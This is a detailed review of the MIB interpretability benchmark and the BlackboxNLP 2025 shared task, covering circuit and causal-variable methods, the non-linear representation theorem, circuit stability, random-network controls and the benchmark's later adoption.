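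Path scoring did well on GPT-2 but not on Qwen, where its CPR on the Mary and John task was close to the 0.28 for random circuits. Brunello and colleagues think the search found too few edges, because Qwen has more layers and therefore many more possible paths. A lower threshold might fix this, at a higher cost in computing time. (The organizers' table lists the CMD of 0.54 under arithmetic on Llama, but the team reports it for multiple choice on Qwen and did not test Llama.)

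The organizers overstated path scoring's results on Qwen when they wrote that all submissions performed "especially well", with scores better than or comparable to the strongest baselines. They also seem to have compared the entries' private scores with the baselines' public scores, since their figures for integrated gradients match MIB's public results and differ from the private ones above. This affects the most impressive result on GPT-2, the hybrid ensemble's CPR of 2.43, which is a private score. The best baseline, exact edge patching, has a public score of 2.30, and the ensemble gets 2.23 on the public test set. The ensemble may or may not be better than exact patching, but it is at least competitive and doesn't need a separate run for every edge.

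The Technion entry, which the organizers singled out for strong CMD scores, does no better than the baseline on any of the six measures in the table. It covered nine of the eleven pairs, far more than its competitors, and looks better on some of the pairs outside the table. On the Mary and John task with Llama, for example, its CPR was 2.39, compared with 2.08 for a public baseline. Its worst result was on multiple choice with Llama, where its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching. Neither the team nor the organizers explain this. Bootstrapping could be the cause if the team used it there, because it worsened the CMD from 0.14 to 0.33 in their validation tests on multiple choice with Qwen.

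Two teams also had trouble matching published baseline scores. Mondorf and colleagues said they "could not precisely reproduce the baselines" on the public data. Nikankin and colleagues report a CPR of 2.49 for their greedy baseline on GPT-2, while MIB's published score for integrated gradients is 1.85. Their improved version scores 2.51 on the public test set, but their leaderboard entry scores 1.89 on the private one. Differences in code or settings may explain much of this, since the published baseline changed little between the two test sets. A benchmark is meant to make results comparable across papers, but these gaps are larger than many of the improvements the teams reported.

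### Why no method won on both scores

The organizers found "no clear winner" and concluded that the best method depends on the metric. This is partly due to how the two scores are defined. For any one set of circuits, CMD must be at least CPR − 1, because faithfulness above 1 adds equally to both. Circuits with a CPR of 2.43 would therefore have a CMD of at least 1.43. The hybrid ensemble could report both a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 only because MIB allows a method to build different circuits for each score.

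A single method could still win on both metrics, but it would have to separate helpful edges from harmful ones to get a high CPR and include both kinds in about the right balance to get a low CMD. Bootstrapping could improve CPR while worsening CMD. On GPT-2, it raised Nikankin and colleagues' validation CPR from 2.93 to 3.19 and their CMD from 0.04 to 0.10. For Qwen on the Mary and John task, CPR rose from 2.26 to 2.62 and CMD from 0.03 to 0.28. The team therefore used bootstrapping for CPR and a fixed share of positive edges for CMD.

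Later work shows the same split. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that Matryoshka Attribution, a recent method, overshoots the full model's behavior on GPT-2. This improves one of its two MIB scores, CPR, and worsens the other, CMD. They claimed a win for their own method only on CMD.

### Two variations on DAS

In the causal variable track, Lea Hirlimann and colleagues modified distributed alignment search (DAS), the best baseline, which learns the directions in a hidden vector that play the role of a variable. One version passes the features through tanh, a function that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The other adds a small neural network:

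*h* = GeLU(*W_u x*), then *x̂* = tanh(*W_d h*)

Here *x* holds the features, *W_u* and *W_d* are learned matrices, and GeLU is a smooth function that lets large positive numbers through and suppresses negative ones. The network can mix features in ways that a rotation can't.

The table gives average accuracy over layers in percent, with the best layer in parentheses. A dash means the team did not submit a result.

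| Variable | DAS | With tanh | With small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent, Llama | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| City's country, Llama | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| City's language, Llama | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Carry in addition, Llama | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |
| Answer position, Llama | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| Answer letter, Llama | 94 (100) | – | 95 (100) |
| Answer position, Qwen | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |
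| Answer letter, Qwen | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |

The gains of 8 to 12 points on the city questions (RAVEL) are the largest in this track. They matter most for questions about a city's country, where DAS had scored only slightly above the 50 percent that an intervention with no effect would score. The organizers list two test sets for each of the other tasks but only one figure for RAVEL, so these results may not come from data hidden from the team.

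MIB's creators had suggested that models might store the carry in a non-linear form that DAS can't isolate. The tanh version did not improve on DAS, scoring 53 percent, one point lower. The team submitted no result for the more flexible network, so the suggestion remains open.

It is also unclear whether the improvements came from non-linear features. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, the small network operates only during training. MIB requires an invertible featurizer, and a featurizer containing GeLU could not be inverted because GeLU can give the same output for two different inputs. If the network is not used after training, the final features may be ordinary directions that DAS could in principle have learned too, in which case the gain would come from better training. Elsewhere, though, the organizers credit "nonlinear mediator types". They also caution that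 a flexible featurizer can find variables the model doesn't contain, and ask for more controls.

The proceedings include reports from the three circuit teams but none from Hirlimann's team. The organizers' two-paragraph description omits the settings that produced the best causal variable results in the competition.

### Coverage, cost and upkeep

Most cells for new entries in the organizers' circuit results table are blank. Path scoring and each ensemble have scores for only three of eleven model-task pairs. No circuit team submitted results for the science questions on Llama, and the organizers list no entry for the small model with a known circuit, the only test in the track that checks edges against a right answer. The causal variable track had no entries for Gemma, the science questions or the Mary and John task.

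The organizers point out that a blank cell needn't mean a method is slow, as a team may have lacked memory or access to processors before the deadline. They did not measure running time, and they say a direct comparison of how much computation the methods use would help future researchers choose between them. Without that comparison, the hybrid ensemble's gain is hard to judge, because the ensemble requires three sets of attribution scores, 1,000 steps of mask training and a search for good settings, while the baseline needs only one set of scores. Integer programming required so much computation that the Technion team limited the experiments in their report to the three smaller models, and it produced what they called "modest faithfulness gains".

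The competition's infrastructure worked in its first year. Outside teams used the common data and code and submitted working methods, which were scored on examples the teams had not seen. Maintaining this infrastructure takes work. A file list on Hugging Face, which hosts the leaderboard, shows 108 changes by five contributors, including a fix for submissions on the science questions. But only two groups without ties to the benchmark took part, so the competition is weak evidence that the field had accepted MIB as its standard.

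### Entries after November 2025

The organizers kept the leaderboard open after the workshop. On December 18, 2025, Corti, a healthcare AI company based in Copenhagen, announced that its method GIM had reached first place (Corti, 2025). In the press release, Corti called MIB "the industry standard" and listed five universities and cities whose researchers maintain it, but did not include the Technion, where Belinkov conceived the benchmark.

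*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* describes GIM, a variant of attribution patching. An attention head divides its attention among tokens so that the shares add up to 1. If a head gives half its attention to each of two tokens that carry the same information, removing either one shifts the attention to the other and leaves the output unchanged. The gradients for both tokens are then close to zero, even though removing both would change the output a great deal. When GIM computes gradients, it recalculates the shares as though attention were spread more evenly, so it is less likely to miss an important connection when two tokens carry the same information.

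GIM also corrects for double counting. An attention head can multiply together two quantities that depend on the same input. If an input of 3 becomes 3 × 4 = 12 in one and 3 × 5 = 15 in the other, the product is 180, and setting the input to zero lowers it by 180. The ordinary gradient estimate of this drop is 360, because it counts the effect through each factor in full, so GIM halves the estimate. A third change keeps the network's rescaling of hidden vectors fixed, so that removing one component doesn't make the others appear to grow.

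On the public test set, GIM has an average CPR of 2.13 over all eleven pairs, compared with 1.56 for integrated gradients on the inputs. For Qwen on multiple choice, it scores 2.47, about twice the hybrid ensemble's 1.22. On GPT-2 the two are almost equal, at 2.24 and 2.23, and exact patching scores higher, at 2.30. On CMD, GIM is only about as good as integrated gradients. Its developers suggest that GIM is better at telling helpful edges from harmful ones, which doesn't help on CMD because that metric ranks edges by absolute score.

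Corti describes GIM as having the "highest known accuracy" for finding the components behind a behavior, but does not mention that its lead depends on the choice of metric. Still, a company outside academic NLP thought a high rank on MIB was worth a press release. Unlike most of the 2025 circuit entries, GIM has results for every model and task in the main comparison. Jing Huang of Stanford University co-wrote both the GIM and MIB papers, so the method's development was not entirely independent of the benchmark's.

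Researchers can also use MIB without entering the competition. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses MIB's public prompts, counterfactuals, circuit sizes and formulas to study the questions that models get wrong. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses CPR and CMD but adds subject-verb agreement as a task and tests two models that MIB doesn't include. The leaderboard has no comparable scores for those models or that task, even though the metrics have the same names.

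## Theory, statistical checks and replication: what a good score leaves unproved

A method can get a high score on MIB for the wrong reasons. A flexible featurizer might supply the answer itself, and a faithful circuit might look quite different if the researcher used other sentences. Since mid-2025, researchers have examined these risks with a theorem, resampling experiments and tests on random networks. In 2026, the BlackboxNLP organizers invited people to re-test published studies.

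### A map that fits any algorithm

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a variable, such as the carry in 17 + 25, by rotating hidden vectors into a new space and then swapping features between two inputs. The definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map, not just rotations. Researchers have reason to look beyond rotations because language models seem to encode some things in curved shapes. For example, the days of the week form a circle.

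Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task. The fit is perfect, whatever variables the algorithm uses. The proof rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never lead to the same hidden state.
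- At every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a dimension to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues show that Transformers with random starting weights almost surely lose no information, if we ignore rounding. A language model with a large vocabulary might have a few answers that no hidden state can produce, though this seems rare in practice.

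The proof builds the map one layer at a time. In the new space, every dimension holds a number that identifies the whole input, which is possible because there are more real numbers than texts. One of these dimensions is labelled "carry". On 17 + 25, all the dimensions hold codes for 17 + 25. The researcher then replaces the carry dimension with its value from 30 + 47, which leaves a mixture of two codes that no ordinary input produces. The map can therefore be defined to send this mixture back to an unused hidden state from which the network answers 32, as the algorithm requires. There is always such a state available, because uncountably many states lead to a given answer and there are only countably many possible mixtures.

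The map does the arithmetic, and the network only supplies a hidden state from which it produces the answer 32. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting and note that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

They therefore tried to train such maps. The first task was to decide whether two pairs of objects match in the same way, meaning both pairs are equal or both are unequal. With a rotation as the map, a small network trained on this task seemed to compute the two comparisons in its early layers, and accuracy dropped in the third layer. With an invertible neural network as the map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80 percent even on networks with random weights. But for an algorithm that copies the first object and does the rest in one step, accuracy stayed near 50 percent with every kind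 of map, probably because even the invertible network was too small.

The second task was the Mary and John task, on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm picks the answer using one variable, which records whether the second pair of names repeats the order of the first. With a non-linear map, accuracy reached 100 percent on models with random weights. These models can't do the task, which breaks the theorem's last assumption, yet the map still fitted them. The algorithm could also be aligned with the two smallest models, which never learn the task even when fully trained, though less well than with the versions of them that had random weights.

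Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through its training. It began to learn the task at about step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave almost perfect accuracy at every stage, even before that point, whereas accuracy with a rotation rose roughly as the model improved. The researchers intuitively see this as a sign that the rotation measures something real, but say they cannot justify that formally.

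In a further test, the flexible map's accuracy was low when the sentences used names that had not appeared in its training data. The map had apparently learned what to do with particular names.

### Which MIB results the theorem affects

The theorem does not affect MIB's circuit track, where researchers replace values in the model's own components and do not train a map. It also has little effect on the causal variable baselines, because only DAS learns its features, and it does so only by rotation.

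The theorem matters most for the non-linear entries in the 2025 shared task. MIB accepts any invertible featurizer, and the maps in the proof are invertible. A team could in principle upload an eight-layer invertible network and get a very high score for the carry without discovering anything about the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* cites the theorem in its warning about flexible featurizers and compares the risk to the old problem of probes that memorize.

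The results suggest that the actual entries did not invent variables. The tanh version did about as well on the city questions as the version with a small neural network. If the gains had come from flexibility alone, the neural network version should have gained more, since it is more flexible. The tanh version also did not improve on DAS for the carry, though a map that could invent variables presumably would have.

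MIB's private test sets protect some tasks better than others. The private set for the Mary and John task uses new names, and the flexible map failed on new names. Addition is less protected because there are at most 10,000 pairs of numbers with up to two digits. The training set has 34,400 examples, so a featurizer could have been trained on most of the private sums.

This makes it harder to test Mueller and colleagues' suggestion that models store the carry in a non-linear form. A researcher who finds a carry with a flexible map learns very little unless the map also works on numbers it was not trained on. Evidence from differences between layers also depends on a restricted map. In MIB's multiple-choice task, the position of the answer appears in earlier layers than its letter, which supports the proposed algorithm. But in Sutter and colleagues' experiment, the differences between layers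 vanished once the map was flexible enough.

Restricting the map to linear functions reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Sutter and colleagues found that a rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that rotations can also learn part of a task. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps combine causally unrelated features into something that resembles the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Plain rotations failed to find meaningful representations in the harder tasks, while maps that combined a rotation with a more general linear function made false discoveries more likely. DAS as MIB uses it is less prone to false discoveries than these more general maps, but it may miss variables that exist.

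### Generalization and control tasks

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem but disputes the conclusions drawn from it. It compares the result to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who showed that on a naive definition almost any physical system implements a computation. It argues that a network may implement an algorithm in this minimal sense without the algorithm explaining much. A good explanation should also help us predict what the system will do with inputs we haven't tried.

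Suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both don't. If the child does this by comparing the shapes, comparing the faces and then comparing the two results, we would expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. The map in the proof supports no such prediction, because it consists of codes for known inputs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behavior on altered versions of a task, such as a price question asked in Turkish lira. Sutter and colleagues also think generalization should play a crucial role, so the two papers are closer than the word "vacuous" in the theorem paper's abstract suggests.

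Some researchers use only linear maps and explain why. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), which uses DAS to study how language models keep track of different points of view, cites the theorem and lists its linear map as one of several safeguards.

NLP researchers had already had a similar argument about probes. Tiago Pimentel, who supervised the work on the theorem, had shown in 2020 that a perfect probe would find the same amount of information at every layer. That result, like the theorem, assumed that the network loses no information. In both cases, researchers with a powerful enough tool will find what they are looking for everywhere, so they have to decide how powerful a tool to allow. According to Sutter and colleagues, the probing literature never settled this question.

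It did produce some useful remedies. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which a researcher gives every word a random label. Each "gave" might get label 7 and each "store" label 2, wherever they occur. The researcher then trains the same kind of probe on these labels. Since the labels are meaningless, the probe can do well only by memorizing which word has which label. The probe's selectivity is the difference between the two results:

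selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 97 percent on parts of speech and 95 percent on random labels has a selectivity of only 2 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech. A probe that scores 94 and 60 percent is much better evidence, despite its lower accuracy, because its selectivity is 34 points.

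Researchers have applied this idea to causal abstraction, and it would suit MIB. For the carry, someone could randomly assign a made-up carry of 0 or 1 to each of the 100 pairs of ones digits, then train the featurizer to raise or lower the answer by 10 when two inputs have different made-up carries. If this worked as well as it does for the real carry, the real carry's score would mostly reflect the power of the featurizer. The shared task's organizers asked for more controls, and this one would require a second round of training but no new data from the model.

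### How much circuits change from sample to sample

Methods for finding circuits don't need a learned map, but the circuit they find can depend on the sample of sentences used. They average each edge's score over those sentences and keep the edges above a cutoff. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much the circuit changes with the sentences and the settings. They studied attribution patching and its variants, including integrated gradients on the inputs, the best method overall in MIB. They tested GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on the Mary and John task, subject-verb agreement, and completing a phrase with a year later than the one it mentions.

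They began with single edges. An edge's effect varies from sentence to sentence, and they described this with the coefficient of variation,

CV = *σ* / |*μ*|

where *μ* is the edge's mean effect and *σ* the standard deviation across sentences. With exact patching on GPT-2 small, the CV was often about 0.5. With attribution patching it often exceeded 1, so the approximation adds a good deal of noise to effects that already vary.

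If an edge's effect has a coefficient of variation (CV) of 1 across sentences, the standard error of its mean effect over 100 sentences would be only a tenth of the mean. But when many edges have similar averages, even small errors push some of them over the cutoff and others under it, which changes the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues measured these changes with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of edges in at least one of them. They also recorded each circuit's error, the share of inputs on which it gives a different answer from the full model. These are averages over models and tasks:

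| Change to the data | Overlap between circuits (Jaccard) | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences redrawn from the same set, with repeats | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New sentences of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

When two circuits are the same size, an index of 0.561 means they share about 72 percent of their edges, and 0.790 means they share about 88 percent.

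There are two reasons to read the table with caution. First, bootstrapping, or redrawing sentences with repeats, is supposed to imitate drawing a fresh sample of the same size, so the two procedures should give similar results. But the fresh samples gave much more stable circuits, which might be because the datasets differed in size. Second, the team did not paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement, a task on which circuits had high error rates in at least one of the models. The results in the last row would probably look worse if that task were included.

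The settings have a more striking effect. The next table shows seven circuits for the years task, all from the instruction-tuned Llama model. Overlap is measured against the median circuit, the most typical of the seven. Unless a row is marked otherwise, the method adds up the scores and takes replacement values from the changed sentence.

| Method | Edges | Circuit error | Overlap with median circuit |
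|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 23 | 0.20 | 0.417 |
| Gradient at the two end points only | 16 | 0.20 | 0.419 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 17 | 0.20 | 0.098 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 16 | 0.20 | 0.571 |
| Same, with median scores | 10 | 0.20 | 0.086 |
| Same, with average replacement values | 28 | 0.19 | 1.000 |
| Same, with averages for each position | 33 | 0.41 | 0.298 |

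Six of the seven circuits have practically the same error, but they are different circuits. The circuit with 10 edges shares 3 of them with the median circuit, and the one with 17 shares 4. A researcher could have published any of the six, with an account of what its edges do, and reported the same faithfulness. Some of the low overlap is due to size, since a circuit with 10 edges can't have an index above 0.36 with one that has 28.

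On the Mary and John task in the same model, two settings produced circuits with only one edge in common. This small overlap matters less because all seven circuits were poor, each giving a different answer from the model on more than two-thirds of the sentences.

The circuits in these comparisons are tiny. In GPT-2 small, MIB's 2 percent circuit would have more than 200 edges, and all the circuits up to that size contribute only 3.4 percent of a MIB score. MIB rankings could therefore be fairly stable even if small circuits are not. But small circuits are the ones people can read and explain, so the instability affects the explanations more than the leaderboard. The lack of error bars is a more direct problem for the leaderboard, because the shared task's tables give one number per method and task, and several methods differ by only a few hundredths.

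Méloux and colleagues also varied the counterfactual input by adding random noise of different strengths to the word vectors. As the noise grew, different edges became important, and the overlap between circuits was most erratic at a strength of about 0.2. MIB avoids this variation by fixing its counterfactuals. This makes comparisons fair, but any circuit found this way is defined relative to those counterfactuals.

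They recommend that researchers rerun their method on at least 100 bootstrap samples and report the average overlap and the variation in error. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average index is above 0.8, though their own average under bootstrapping is well below that. They would also like researchers to justify their settings, check how much the settings matter, and try counterfactuals of different strengths. In the shared task, the Technion team had already used bootstrapping to choose edges, which is different from reporting how much the final circuit varies.

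The study has limits, most of which Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. They tested only attribution patching and related methods, and GIM, which later topped the MIB leaderboard, may behave differently. The Jaccard index treats every edge alike, so the important edges could be stable while the others change. Instability also doesn't prove that a network has no single correct circuit, since some of it may be noise that more data or better approximations would remove.

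### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found statistically significant activity. A scanner measures so many points in the brain that some will appear to respond by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper by Maxime Méloux and others, applies the lesson to neural networks. It calls an explanation a "dead salmon" when a method produces it for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism, such as a network with random weights. The paper collects examples for nearly every method discussed so far. Earlier studies had found plausible results on random networks using saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders. Méloux and co-authors had done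 the same with circuits, and Sutter and colleagues with causal abstraction.

The remedy it tests is simple. The researcher runs the same analysis on the trained model and on *B* copies with random weights, then computes

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

If none of 100 copies matches the trained model, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 copies, *p* would still be below 0.05.

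The paper applies this to three kinds of linear probe. On the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT did far better than random guessing. None did significantly better than probes on copies of BERT with random weights, although the later layers showed an upward trend. Random weights still give each word its own vector, so a probe can learn that "awful" tends to occur in bad reviews. Random guessing was therefore the wrong comparison. BERT may still learn something about sentiment that the test could have missed, because the probes used only 1,000 sentences and one average vector for each.

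For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than random networks. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already in the word vectors. The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia. Before the first layer, the word vectors already explained about 45 percent of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 percent, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained model was clearly ahead of the random one, so the effect in this case was real.

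BlackboxNLP's founders described the same problem with probes and random networks in 2019. The 2025 paper turns an occasional check into a general test. MIB's random circuits are a different control, showing how an arbitrary ranking of edges scores on a trained model. A random network would instead show how well a method scores when there is nothing to find.

Comparison with random networks can't solve every problem, and the paper's main concern is a trained network that has several correct-looking explanations. In its smallest example, two components A and B each copy an input *X*, which is 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either component is 1. Setting B to 0 doesn't change the output, so a circuit with only A is perfectly faithful, and a circuit with only B is equally faithful and just as small. Neither circuit shows that the network has a spare pathway. A researcher can reveal it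 by setting A to 1 when *X* is 0. The network then outputs 1, while anyone who thought that only B mattered would expect 0.

MIB would handle this example better than a test that switches components off, because it takes replacement values from a changed input. When *X* is 0 and the changed input is 1, component B gets a 1, and the circuit with only A wrongly outputs 1. But real models have many spare pathways, some active only in certain contexts, like the backup heads in the Mary and John circuit. Researchers can't know in advance which replacements will reveal these pathways.

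Interchange interventions, the basis of MIB's other track, also distinguish the candidates in this example, but the paper warns that they test only one proposed algorithm at a time. A 90 percent score for one algorithm doesn't rule out the same score for another that contradicts it.

The paper considers several objections. One is that better methods will fix these failures without any special statistics. The paper responds that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe capacity, were statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. Another objection is that usefulness matters more than finding the true mechanism, a view close to the one Nanda's team adopted in 2025. The paper agrees with much of this view but points out that a method can look useful on a benchmark for the same bad reasons, so usefulness also needs a comparison with random networks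 and an estimate of uncertainty. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

It recommends that researchers state what they are trying to explain, which explanations they considered, how they measure error, and how uncertain the result is. Several of the controls it suggests don't require retraining the model, such as shuffling the labels, rotating the hidden vectors at random, or randomizing one block of layers at a time.

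### The 2026 Reproducibility Challenge

The organizers of BlackboxNLP (2026) cite the dead salmon paper as one reason for their Reproducibility Challenge, which belongs to that year's special track on reproducibility. The challenge has four themes:

- **Baselines:** tuning the original comparison methods properly, strengthening trivial ones, or adding newer competitors.
- **Ablation:** removing parts of a method, using the original code, to see which parts produce the result.
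- **Generalizability:** trying the method on other models, tasks or software.
- **Benchmarking and evaluation:** using other metrics, or asking people whether the method is useful to them.

The theme on baselines addresses Belinkov's 2023 complaint about missing baselines. The theme on generalizability corresponds to the test that showed the weakness of Sutter and colleagues' flexible map.

Unlike the 2025 shared task, the challenge has no common data or ranking, and entrants choose a paper and a theme. This suits a field whose claims take many forms, but the results won't be comparable in the way MIB scores are. BlackboxNLP's call allows six pages, compared with four for the shared task's reports, and reviewers judge the papers without knowing who wrote them.

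The organizers say they want to enrich earlier work, not to question its validity, and they "explicitly welcome and encourage negative results". Both statements probably help attract entries, since many potential entrants will know the people whose work they re-test.

The organizers' seven references come from both communities. Arad and colleagues' defense of sparse autoencoders and a 2023 BlackboxNLP paper by Nanda and others appeared at ACL venues. Two more are LessWrong posts. In one, Wes Gurnee reported that the errors sparse autoencoders make when they rebuild a vector are "empirically pathological". The other, from 2026, found that activation oracles, a newer kind of interpretability tool, are hard to use. The remaining three are preprints. The ACL workshop's organizers treat forum posts as evidence about methods, the kind of credit across communities that people on both sides had found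 lacking.

The organizers cite these references to explain why they think the challenge is needed, not as a list of papers to re-test. In the description, they invite work on recent research "published in the NLP community", but they don't make clear whether replicating a result that appeared only on a blog would qualify.

Entries were due at the end of July 2026, and the organizers scheduled the workshop for October 28 or 29. A search for the proceedings found no papers from the challenge, so it is unknown which results entrants re-tested and which held up.

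## Citations, surveys and later use: how far the standards have spread

If the workshops and the benchmark changed how people work, later papers should use the same methods and report the same metrics. Citations alone are weaker evidence, because a researcher can cite a benchmark without running it.

### Citations and opinions in NLP

The largest count is in *From Insights to Actions*, where Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) asked whether interpretability and analysis research influences the rest of NLP. They started with every paper at ACL and EMNLP from 2018 to 2023, then added the papers these cite and the papers that cite them, for a total of 185,384. They took the original papers' tracks from conference records and trained a classifier to predict the track of each added paper from its title and abstract. The classifier was right on 78 percent of one hand-labeled set and 88 percent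 of another.

The two conferences had 90 interpretability papers in 2020 and 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track in the comparison. A few highly cited papers can distort average citation counts, so the team calculated the chance that a random interpretability paper has more citations than a random paper from another track in the same year. Interpretability had a modest lead over machine translation in 2023, with a chance of 57.1 percent. Only the tracks on ethics and on large language models did better than interpretability that year.

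Most citations of interpretability papers came from outside the subfield, though this was not unusual among the tracks. Other researchers cited the influential interpretability papers mostly as background, less often for a method, and least often to compare results. If researchers shared baselines and metrics, they would cite papers for methods and to compare results.

The team also read the titles and abstracts of 456 papers from outside the subfield. Semantic Scholar, the source of the citation data, marks these papers as highly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. More than a third proposed new methods. Many of these were ways to reduce bias or to make better use of the examples in a prompt, so they are weak evidence about the influence of circuits or probes. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, 28 were not highly influenced by any interpretability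 paper.

Mosbach and colleagues surveyed 138 people between March and June 2024, of whom 61 percent did not work on interpretability. Of the 138, 133 considered interpretability research important. Among those who worked on other topics, 60 percent said it gave them research ideas and 65 percent said it changed their picture of what models can do. Most respondents thought NLP would have progressed more slowly over the previous five years without it, but few thought progress would have been impossible. Interpretability researchers rated its contribution lower than others did, perhaps because they know the field better, or because they were judging the average paper while outsiders see only the best-known ones.

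The survey probably overstates the support. The team advertised it partly through their own networks, and 41 percent of respondents were doctoral students. The respondents they thank by name include several people who have organized BlackboxNLP, such as Aaron Mueller and Yuval Pinter.

Mosbach and colleagues also asked what was missing, and a quarter of the answers mentioned the lack of a big picture or unified understanding. The next most common complaints were that the work wasn't useful in practice, didn't improve models and didn't lead to action. Ten percent mentioned disagreement over which methods are reliable, which makes it unclear how to evaluate the work. A benchmark like MIB mainly addresses this last complaint.

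The citation graph can't show whether the NLP and mechanistic interpretability (MI) communities cite each other, because its starting set leaves out BlackboxNLP, the machine learning conferences, and the blogs and forums where most MI research first appeared. Survey respondents named some MI papers and blog posts as influences on their own work, so at least some NLP researchers were reading MI research by 2024. This doesn't show whether MI researchers were reading NLP research, which was the question behind most of the complaints about missing citations.

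### Methods that passed through BlackboxNLP

The history of individual methods shows more about how ideas spread. Five BlackboxNLP papers are useful cases, although they are well known and so are bound to look influential.

Atticus Geiger and colleagues published their work on interchange interventions at the 2020 BlackboxNLP workshop. Five years later, Mueller and colleagues used such interventions to score most of MIB's causal variable track. Nicola De Cao and colleagues published a paper on learned masks in 2022, and three of the five methods that Mueller and colleagues compared in the track used masks.

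Attribution patching, an idea from the MI community, took more steps to spread. *Circuit Fingerprints* credits its use on edges to Neel Nanda and to Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Arthur Conmy. Syed and colleagues published "Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery" at the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2024. In this case researchers did compare a new method with a strong alternative, the older ACDC, which Conmy had helped develop. Also in 2024, Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and the Technion's Yonatan Belinkov published a version with integrated gradients. It became MIB's best circuit method overall and the baseline that shared task teams tried to beat.

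MIB cites neither of the other two papers. Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that a model trained on a board game represents the board linearly. Because this finding is about one model, there was no obvious way to enter it in a benchmark. Circuit-Tracer, a software library, appeared at the 2025 workshop, after MIB.

MIB therefore used or tested three of the five. The workshop's contribution is hard to isolate. Geiger, Hanna and Belinkov co-wrote MIB and would have known these methods wherever they had appeared. The attribution patching paper was also circulating before the workshop published it. *Circuit Fingerprints* and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) cite the 2023 version, while *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) cites the one in the workshop proceedings. BlackboxNLP provided peer review and an NLP audience, but the method might well have spread without the workshop.

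### Papers that use MIB

On the benchmark's website, Mueller and colleagues propose MIB "as a stable standard". Four searches that included the benchmark's name found fifteen technical papers from 2026, not counting reports on the shared task. At least six of the fifteen report results on MIB's tasks using its metrics or protocol. The sample can't show what share of interpretability papers use MIB, because the searches favored papers that mention it.

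Two of the six papers are about causal variables. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) introduces a method that describes hidden vectors by the region they fall in as well as by their direction. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) tests a new way to learn which part of a vector carries a variable. The other four papers are about circuits.

| Paper | Taken from MIB | Changed or added |
|---|---|---|
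| *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* | Circuit tasks for Llama, CMD, published baseline scores | No CPR; averages over three runs |
| *Circuit Fingerprints* | Prompts for two tasks, CPR and CMD | Another task, other models |
| *From Directions to Regions* | City and multiple-choice data, masks, published baseline scores | A new kind of feature |
| *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* | Prompts, counterfactuals, CPR and CMD | Separate study of wrong answers |
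| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Circuit tasks, all four models, evaluation code | Tests of removing the circuit |
| *Programmable Semantic Interventions* | Causal variable tasks, choice of layers and tokens | Comparison with random directions |

Researchers can save work by reusing a benchmark's published scores, as two of the six papers did. *From Directions to Regions* takes the older methods' scores from the MIB paper and adds its own, measured on the validation data. On multiple choice, its features beat those of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by up to 15 points. On Gemma they come close to a mask on plain dimensions but don't beat this simple baseline, which SAEs had also failed to beat. The comparison with published scores assumes that the data and settings match closely enough, which is uncertain because two shared task teams had trouble reproducing MIB's baselines.

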